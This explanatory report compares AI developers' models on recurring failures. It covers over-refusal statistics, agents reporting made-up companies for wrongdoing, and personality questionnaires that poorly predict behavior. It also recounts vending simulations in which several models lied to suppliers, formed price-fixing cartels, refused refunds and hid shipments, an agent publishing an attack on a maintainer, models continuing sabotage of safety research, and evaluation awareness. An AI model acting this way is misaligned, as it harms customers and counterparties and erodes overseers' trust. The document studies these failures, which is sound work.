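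Anthropic's newer models refuse much less. Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, and Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, can seem more prudish. Separate classifiers screen its conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that they block some harmless requests about cybersecurity. A user might attribute a refusal to Claude's character when a classifier caused it.

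A model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on an over-refusal test. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse when they should, by asking them to argue for causes such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without jailbreaking. Gemini may well lecture people less than Claude does, but this could be partly because it also accepts requests it should refuse.

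*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of moral priorities. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. For example, a company asks how to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets profit against fairness. They then scored how strongly each answer from twelve Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models favored either value. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

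The models disagreed partly along developer lines. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. Claude models were the most likely to decline a questionable request, usually with an explanation or an alternative. OpenAI's o3 more often refused without saying why, which is less helpful but less preachy. Grok 4 was the most willing to answer requests that other models turned down.

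This is probably the best evidence that a developer's models share a moral style, because the study includes several models from most of the developers. But its list of values came from an earlier study of the values Claude expresses in conversations, so it may capture Claude's values better than Grok's. The study also relied heavily on Claude models to generate and score the material, and the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

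Agents can also act on a moral judgment by reporting someone. To test this with Petri, Anthropic gave an agent a routine job at a made-up company, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. The agent had powerful tools and permission to act on its own. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for attempted whistleblowing, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and GPT-5 scored about 0.25.

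The setup strongly affected every model's score. Without the permission to act independently, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05, and the other models' scores fell to or near their lowest levels. Scores also fell when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models still tried to report companies for obviously harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. Those reports are moralizing by any reasonable definition, while a report of serious fraud might not be.

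GPT-5's low score fits the January 2026 results, in which GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps nobody had asked for, and the radio experiment, in which GPT's station hardly mentioned politics. Newer Claude models still do some reporting. Anthropic found about as much of it in Opus 4.8 as in Sonnet 4.6, and advises against giving these models both powerful tools and information that could look like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution.

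A model that rarely refuses requests in conversation can still report wrongdoing once it has an email account. Grok 4 refused least in *Stress-Testing Model Specs* but reported wrongdoing almost as readily as Claude Opus 4.1. Claude had high rates of both. A chat test of moralizing could therefore falsely reassure Grok's users.

Public campaigning by agents is even harder to compare. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from many developers, so the incident alone can't be attributed to any one of them. No one seems to have counted unrequested moral remarks in ordinary agent work, although people complain about these more than any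 other form of moralizing.

### What has been measured for each developer

In the table below, "replicated" means at least two separately designed tests found the same tendency in a developer's models. "Single study" means the finding depends on one test or one tool, and repeated rounds of Petri count as one. "No data" means no test described above shows whether the developer differs from others.

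| Failure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Replicated: 2025 models often declined when unsure, Fable 5.1 guesses more | Replicated: o3 and GPT-5 often guessed | Single study: Gemini 4 models rarely guess | Single study: Grok 4 misreported its actions |
| Sycophancy | Replicated: Sonnet 4.5 low in conversation | Single study: o3 low in one test, GPT-5.2 high in another | Replicated: Flash models high in conversation | Single study: Grok 4 between the extremes |
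| Blandness | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Moralizing | Replicated: models up to 2025 refused often | Single study: GPT-5 rarely reported wrongdoing | Single study: Gemini 2.5 Pro often reported wrongdoing | Single study: Grok 4 often reported wrongdoing |

All three findings about xAI concern Grok 4 and come from Petri, a tool built by a competitor. Most of the replicated findings describe models that their developers have since replaced. Only one includes a 2026 model, Fable 5.1, which guesses more readily, contrary to Anthropic's earlier reputation.

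## Do models' answers to personality questionnaires predict what they do?

General personality questionnaires have mostly failed to predict how models behave in tests. Questions about one specific behavior do better, but often only when the model can still see its answers while it acts.

### What the questionnaires seemed to show

Most of this research uses questionnaires written for people. The best-known ones measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). Each item is a short statement such as "I am the life of the party", and the respondent rates how well it fits, usually from 1 to 5. Researchers give a model each statement in a prompt, tell it to reply with a number, and average the ratings for each trait.

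In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two such questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics. They concluded that, with suitable prompts, some models' scores could be about as reliable as people's. Later studies found that model families had consistent and distinct profiles.

These profiles come partly from training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterward, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less. A developer's training could therefore lead all its models to describe themselves similarly, whether or not they act alike.

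An early objection to the reliability tests came from *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023), which points out that Serapio-García and colleagues had a single model play many different people and then treated its answers as those of separate respondents. Testing a questionnaire this way would not show that it measures the model's own personality.

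### Answers that change with the wording

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 statements in three wordings, each taken from an earlier study. They also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with one wording, 3.32 with another and 2.57 with the third. Its scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 29 of 30 comparisons between versions of the questionnaire, and the Llama models' scores did so in 19 to 26.

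ChatGPT's scores on all five traits rose or fell together when the wording changed. With the third wording, they all fell between 2.47 and 2.68. With the first, ChatGPT scored 4.57 on extraversion and 4.27 on neuroticism, which would make it both very outgoing and very anxious. The wording apparently changed which numbers the model tended to choose, whatever the statement was about. Clinical questionnaires have a similar problem. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the answer options on a standard depression inventory, and the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model dropped into a different severity category.

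Newer and larger models answer more consistently. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million answers, mostly from open models of many sizes. They put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. Answers varied less in larger models, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

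Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, which seems a little strong. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Such changes would partly cancel out over the eight or more items that make up a trait, unless a new question order shifted all the answers in the same direction. The variation matters more when the differences between models are small. They may well be small, because larger models tended to converge on an agreeable, calm and conscientious profile.

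Reasoning before each answer made the answers vary more, apparently because the models found different justifications each time. When models could see their earlier answers, the four largest became more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation history made all seven models it tested more consistent. It also found that question order hardly affected two GPT models but clearly changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Consistency within one conversation is weak evidence of a lasting trait, though, because a model may just be continuing the pattern of its earlier answers.

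### Do the answers match behavior?

Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers of 12 models with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. A word-association task measured social bias. To test honesty, the researchers compared each model's confidence with its accuracy and later asked it to rate its confidence again. To test sycophancy, they asked about a moral dilemma, then repeated the question with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

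About 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the models' answers were somewhat related to their behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Of the 12 models, only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

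When the researchers then told the models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Similarly, a shop owner who tells an agent to be firm might get one that describes itself as firm but still grants the same discounts.

One defense of questionnaires is that the Big Five are too general to predict what a model does in a particular task. As Mischel argued, broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people. Much the same team tested this defense in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general, and asked similarly specific questions for the other tasks. They tested 11 models, first with the questions and the task in one conversation and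 then in separate ones. The table shows the correlations between answers and behavior. It uses questions about attitude for honesty and about intention for the other tasks.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do for people, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the first three tasks. Much of this predictive power disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. For sycophancy, the model's behavior changed, although its answers stayed fairly similar. The questions apparently acted as a mild instruction that the model followed while they were in its context. On social bias, the link was stable but reversed, with stronger intentions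 to avoid stereotypes going with more stereotyped associations.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between questionnaire answers and behavior across separate conversations. Even within the same conversation, the link was negative for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (−0.53), while it was 0.75 for Haiku 4.5. Self-descriptions are therefore more trustworthy for some models than for others, even among models from the same developer.

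These correlations compare runs of one model under different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds, so they show whether the model gives in more in runs where it reports a stronger intention to give in. A buyer comparing developers needs to know whether models that describe themselves as cautious act more cautiously than other models, which these correlations don't measure.

### A questionnaire written for language models

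Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers fell into five traits, which also appeared when he analyzed the two halves of the data separately.

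He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated the replies, though no model rated those from its own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | High scorers | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
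| Deference | Stay in scope and withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Are original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. If the scores follow a bell curve, people will also place a model above the median on a trait about 53% of the time when it rates itself above the median. Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this weak correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

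Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, and people rated it as much less guarded still. Verbosity was the only trait on which self-reports and people's ratings agreed somewhat. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), so it may reflect unrequested additions more than length.

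With only 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise. For boldness, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.47. The low average across traits is more certain, with an upper limit of about 0.18.

Two of these traits, deference and boldness, relate to failures discussed earlier, since low deference is close to moralizing and low boldness is close to blandness. Self-reports predicted neither trait. The results for responsiveness also raise a problem for studies that use language models as judges. Self-reports matched model judges' ratings significantly better than people's ratings, and differences in length and formatting did not explain this. A researcher who validated the questionnaire with model judges alone might have concluded that it worked for responsiveness.

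### Values in a questionnaire and in a dilemma

Models can also endorse a value without choosing accordingly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as security, achievement and kindness to others. The models also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions, based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between the values a model endorsed and those it chose averaged 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who answered a smaller set of questions, so a gap between stated and chosen values is not unique to AI.

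In the dilemmas, the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Their questionnaire answers were also similar, except for Gemini's, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have attributed distinctive values to Gemini that its choices in the dilemmas did not show.

The near-perfect agreement probably overstates how alike the models are. The human participants' average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. Some options may have been better advice, which would lead almost any sensible group to the same average ranking. A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model favors each value, and the models differed from people in that.

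*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to measuring action than studies that ask models to choose an option. It asks a model to judge a situation as an observer, then puts the model in the same situation as an agent and logs what it does. The study describes models that call an action wrong as observers but take it as agents, and it concludes that post-training determines whether a model acts in line with its own judgment.

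### Scoring behavior directly

Researchers can avoid relying on models' self-descriptions by putting every model through the same situations and scoring what it does. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) scored ten small models this way on four dimensions: how much irrelevant context changes their output, whether they comply when an instruction conflicts with their usual behavior, how much attention they give to relationships, and how well they perform under stress. In one test, a user disputes the model's opinion five times, starting politely and ending by questioning its competence.

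In disagreements over opinions, Gemma 2 gave in to the user in every scenario, Mistral in 70% of them, and Qwen 3, Exaone 3.5 and Phi-4 Mini in none. Yet Qwen 3 was the most easily misled by questions with false premises, which Gemma 2 mostly resisted. A model's willingness to change its opinion was also unrelated to how well it followed formatting instructions (a correlation of 0.002), so a single compliance score would have hidden these differences.

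All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten scenarios per model. Gemma 3 gave in 50% of the time and its predecessor 100%, but the smaller gap between 50% and 70% could easily be chance. Simple programs scored the responses by looking for keywords and signs of a changed position, and no human checked the scores.

It is also unclear whether the profiles predict behavior elsewhere. Jeong says Mistral's profile matches its behavior in a trust game, where it cooperated in every round even when its partner exploited it. But Exaone 3.5, which never gave in on its opinions, also cooperated in every round. Jeong acknowledges that these comparisons are after-the-fact explanations, not predictions.

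*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) tested whether models' behavioral profiles persist across registers (styles of communication). Within one register, two halves of the test gave nearly the same profile, with a correlation of 0.93. Between registers, correlations averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Models' self-reports differed from these profiles by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, which self-reports often overstated.

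### What this can add to the study of agents

A better defense of questionnaires is that they measure how a model describes its own character. Contreras suggests that training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without making behavior match it. Users encounter this self-description when, for example, they ask a companion app whether it is patient or judgmental, and a stable answer is a real feature of that product.

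The defense doesn't extend to conversation in general, because the replies in Contreras's study were ordinary conversation. A model's self-description can also barely change while the character it is playing fades. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with pronounced traits in long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, their self-ratings rose by an average of 0.20 points, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. An agent that still describes itself as careful after a week of work may no longer be working carefully.

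None of these studies tested whether self-reports predict failures in long autonomous work. Zhao and colleagues came closest, finding a correlation of only 0.07 between self-reported extraversion and energetic conduct in agents' records. But the same records showed stable habits, so the questionnaires' failure is a reason not to use them to find signatures rather than evidence that models have none.

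Researchers could test specific questions more fairly by asking each model, in a separate conversation, how it would respond to a customer's third demand for a discount, and then counting the discounts it grants in repeated runs of the same shop. The study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. It would also need several models from each developer to compare developers, whereas most of the 17 developers in Contreras's study were represented by only one.

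## Do failures carry over to a developer's next version?

Some failures last through several versions of a developer's models, while others disappear and return within weeks. The best evidence comes from Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, because the company has tested a series of new models on much the same task. Five of the six Claude versions compared below deceived others in the simulation. OpenAI's models had a clean record until GPT-6 Sol broke it in September 2026.

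### The September 2026 comparison

Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each run a vending machine alone for a simulated year, six times per model. The three then competed in four games of Vending-Bench Arena, where every agent has a machine at the same location and can email its rivals. The table shows average final balances.

| Model | Alone | In the arena | Predecessor, alone |
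|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | $9,619 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | $9,047 (Grok 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | $11,182 (Claude Opus 5) |

Grok has improved the most. Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35 of its original $500, and Grok 4.5 finished with $3,887. The apparent decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be due to chance, because the $1,947 difference is smaller than the $2,094 spread for Opus 5 on Andon's leaderboard.

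To compare models' honesty, Andon counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Models often misremember prices, and Andon doesn't count these honest mistakes as lies, though they would still be confabulation as defined earlier.

All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices it said its previous distributor had charged. Each was 78% to 80% of what it had really paid. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched the false price. Grok 4.7 claimed that a wholesaler charged $2.45 for a product when the real price was $2.55, and GPT-6 Sol falsely told one supplier that another had quoted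 $23.99.

The models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to negotiation. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 refused to refund customers. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, lied to rivals, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The rule probably misses some lies. A model might deliberately quote a false price after the true one has dropped out of its context, and only its reasoning could reveal the lie. Pillay points out that developers sometimes hide a model's reasoning and show a summary by another model instead. An apparent difference in honesty between two developers' models could therefore partly reflect how much of the reasoning Andon can see. This is less of a problem when comparing versions from one developer that has not changed what it shows.

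### Claude from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

Claude models before Opus 4.6 often refused on ethical grounds to engage in misconduct in the simulation. Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that integrity mattered more than what it could gain from collusion. That changed in February 2026, when, according to Futurism, Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later. Andon Labs found deception and attempts to gain power over others in Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. For example, they lied about refunds and used control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices.

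Opus 4.8 showed none of this deception in May. It still fixed prices, but less often, and when it refused, it usually cited fear of punishment rather than ethics. It was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 had bargained suppliers down to about half the prices that Opus 4.8 accepted.

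Fable 5 followed in June, and some of the old behavior returned. It invented a cheaper offer to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a competitor a dependent customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two versions were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so these runs alone are weak evidence of a change. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate prices was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

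In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), citing Andon's post, reports that Opus 5 made up competing quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke one. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over the six games, compared with $655 for the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 once reasoned that it could save money by not answering customers' requests, since nothing clearly punished this.

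Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four. If the version made no difference, collusion in six of the ten games would split this way only once in 210 times. The two versions faced different opponents, which could have affected how tempting a cartel was. But a lack of willing partners can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

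The table combines Andon's reports on conduct with its scores for running a machine alone. Mentions of price-fixing refer mainly to the arena, where agents have rivals to collude with.

| Version | Deception | Price-fixing | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Less often | $2,992 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Below Opus 4.7 |
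| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | In all six games | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | None | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | None found | None | $7,524 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None found | Not reported | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | None | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | None | $10,537 |

Deception is the most persistent failure here. Five of the six Claude models from Opus 4.6 onward deceived others, and Opus 4.8 was the exception. A prediction that each version would behave like the one before would have been right only three times out of five, because Opus 4.8 differed from both the version before it and the version after it. In this small sample, the family's record was a better guide than the latest version. The reluctance to pay refunds also lasted. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 made false claims about refunds, and Opus 5.5 refused to pay them.

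Every Claude version in the table through Opus 5 fixed prices, but Opus 5.5 did not. The main new failure is lying by an OpenAI model. Grok's scores show a large gain in ability, but they don't show whether its misconduct is new, because Grok 4.3 may have traded too badly to have had many chances to cheat anyone.

However, a failure can carry over to a developer's next version without remaining specific to that developer. In June, lying to suppliers still distinguished Claude from GPT. By September, the newest models from three developers all did it, so doing it no longer set Opus 5.5 apart.

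The newest Claude result, Andon's run of Fable 5.2, shows a different problem. The model spent the whole simulated year suspecting that it was in a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It even recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as each product having a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, since the simulation does include failing suppliers and refund demands. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came 12th.

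Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had also often recognized that they were in a simulation, and used this to excuse price-fixing or not paying refunds. This awareness seems to have persisted while its effect on behavior changed. It also makes versions harder to compare, because a newer model may have been trained on text about the benchmark. Its test would then differ from its predecessor's even if Andon had changed nothing.

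### Sister models

A developer's models from the same generation can differ as much as its successive versions do. GPT-6 Astra never lied in the simulation, but GPT-6 Sol did. Sol reached 93% of Astra's balance at about an eighth of the cost, so a buyer could easily choose it as a cheaper substitute and assume that it wouldn't lie either.

Astra's record may be partly luck. A model that lies in a third of its runs has about a 9% chance of completing six runs without a lie. The difference between Astra and Sol is still more likely real than not, because each run contains thousands of messages and many chances to lie.

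Claude models are a clearer example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked several of them to help with harmless AI safety research. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 partly refused 13.7% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 14.1% and Mythos Preview 33.3%. In another test, the institute gave each model a history in which it had already begun to sabotage such research. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, while Opus 4.8 did so in 1% of cases and Mythos Preview in 7%.

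In these tests, the two successive Opus models were much more alike than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were, though Anthropic released the latter two around the same time. A habit may therefore be specific to one line of a developer's models, such as Opus, rather than common to all of them. But habits can also change within a line, as they did in Sol between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

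The same system card explains why Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. It found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but also easier to cheat and worse at negotiating.

This comes closer to identifying a cause than most evidence about signatures, because Anthropic knows what it changed. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. The scores at two reasoning-effort settings suggest that one of those differences mattered.

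| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.7 earned about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.8 at high effort and about 3.7 times as much at maximum effort. Removing the business training could explain a general loss of skill, but it doesn't obviously explain why Opus 4.8 did worse when it reasoned more. Andon suspects a memory problem. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. The extra text filled its context, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often, and Opus 4.8 may have lost more of what it had learned about its business.

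The card and Andon's post also describe the improvement differently. According to the card, Andon found no clear instances of the kind of concerning conduct seen in earlier models. Andon's post matches the card on deception but gives examples of price-fixing. In one, Opus 4.8 agreed to collude and then raised its drink prices by about 34%. Someone who read only the card could conclude that both the deception and the price-fixing had stopped.

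Honest models do not necessarily earn less. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest balance of all. The trade-off between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 probably came from how Anthropic had taught business skills. When it published the card, Anthropic was working on training to restore those skills without the misconduct. Opus 5 recovered the skills but was also deceptive.

### What system cards and users report

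System cards follow many more behaviors than the vending simulation does, usually by testing a new model alongside its predecessor. For Claude, they show failures moving in different directions at once:

| Behavior | From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Fell substantially | Remained low |
| Inventing facts | Not compared here | Rose slightly |
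| Resisting hidden malicious instructions | Became somewhat worse | Improved |
| Failing to report flawed code | Fell markedly | Not compared here |

Opus 4.8 was also less than half as likely as Opus 4.7 to reason one way in private and act another way. On computer tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, such as tagging a problem report that did not exist, it was less likely than any earlier Claude model to make something up or otherwise cheat.

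A new model can score better overall and still have a particular failure. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was its best-aligned model yet in the automated audit, ahead of Opus 4.8. In the vending simulation, however, Opus 5 was clearly worse than Opus 4.8 on both deception and price-fixing. The audit averages results across many kinds of situations, so improvement in most of them could hide worse behavior in business dealings.

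User complaints provide a rough check on the cards. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, filed 35 complaints about unwarranted refusals in April 2026, a record for one month. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so some of the complaints may concern an earlier version, and a growing number of users would also produce more complaints. But the complaints fit the card's statement that Opus 4.8 refused less. After Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, users complained mainly that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug.

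Over-refusal then returned in a different model line. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that users' objections to Fable 5 included its refusals of harmless science questions, and that Opus 5 addressed them. Part of that problem came from the safeguards around the model, as it did with Fable 5.1. A developer can loosen such safeguards without retraining the model, so a refusal that disappears in a new version may not have come from the old model itself.

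OpenAI has published a similar series for sycophancy. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 scores GPT-4o at 0.145 and GPT-5's main model at 0.052, where lower is better. But in the later benchmark that Wizwand lists, GPT-5.2, the next release in the table, gave in to users more often than GPT-4o. Either sycophancy returned in GPT-5.2, or the two tests measure different things. Finding out which would require running the same test on all three models.

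Launch announcements are a weaker source because they mostly describe improvements. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes mistook a user's message about how to continue a task for a new goal and lost sight of the original request. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does better. An independent test would have to give the old and new models the same interrupted tasks and count how often each drops an earlier instruction.

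The best-described change between Google models comes from the AI Village. Gemini 3 Pro shared its predecessor's mistaken belief in bugs but did not give up. Pillay also reports that it called its tasks "missions" and was more likely to believe that it lived in a simulated reality. It once asked a human to reproduce the bugs it was seeing, and when the human couldn't, it rewrote the episode in its memory so that it had disproved them itself. These are observers' descriptions of two models, so they show how a failure can change form but not how often it does.

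### Why a failure can persist

A developer's models share many of the things that shape behavior, the most visible being a published description of how the model should act. Anthropic calls its version a constitution and says it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI trains its models on principles such as being kind and rationally optimistic. Developers use such descriptions in character training, which rewards the model for responding as the intended assistant would. Successive versions that learn from the same description may well share its side effects. For instance, a constitution that stresses ethical responsibility could make several versions tend to moralize.

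But a shared description can't easily explain why Claude kept lying to suppliers, because the constitution includes honesty among the qualities Claude should have. Versions evidently follow the document to different degrees, since Opus 4.8 was the strongest so far on 8 of the 15 dimensions Anthropic uses to measure how well models follow it. The lying is more likely to come from what training rewarded in practice, as it apparently did in Opus 4.7.

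Reused training material is another possible cause. Preparing tasks, examples and graders is expensive, so developers have good reason to reuse them. If a grader gives high marks to reports that overstate what the agent did, training with that grader will encourage every version to overclaim. The failure would then persist until someone noticed the grader's mistake, even if the developer changed everything else about the model.

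Models can also inherit traits from text that other models wrote. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both list data generated by other models among the training material. If an older Claude model generated some of that data, a newer one could copy its visible habits, such as a recurring phrase or a lecturing tone. A developer can look for text that shows these habits and filter it out.

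Some traits pass from one model to another through training text that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Harmful tendencies also passed on this way.

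The reason is that the two models start from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let d be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher with the trait. Let J describe how the starting model's outputs respond to small changes in each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by about

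η × Jᵀ J d,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and d is η × |J d|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training text is about.

The argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because J and d then describe the wrong starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that traits mostly did not pass between different base models. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to an OpenAI developer, began from the same parameters. Hidden inheritance could plausibly explain why a failure persists across one developer's models, but only when the versions share a starting point. Nobody has shown that any of the failures described in this section spread this way.

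### A failure that lasted a few days

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 shows how quickly training can add a failure. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after widespread complaints.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

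An invented example shows how a modest new signal can have a large effect. Suppose the main grader gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If users' ratings have a weight of w in the total, the scores are:

honest reply: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.6 + 0.2w

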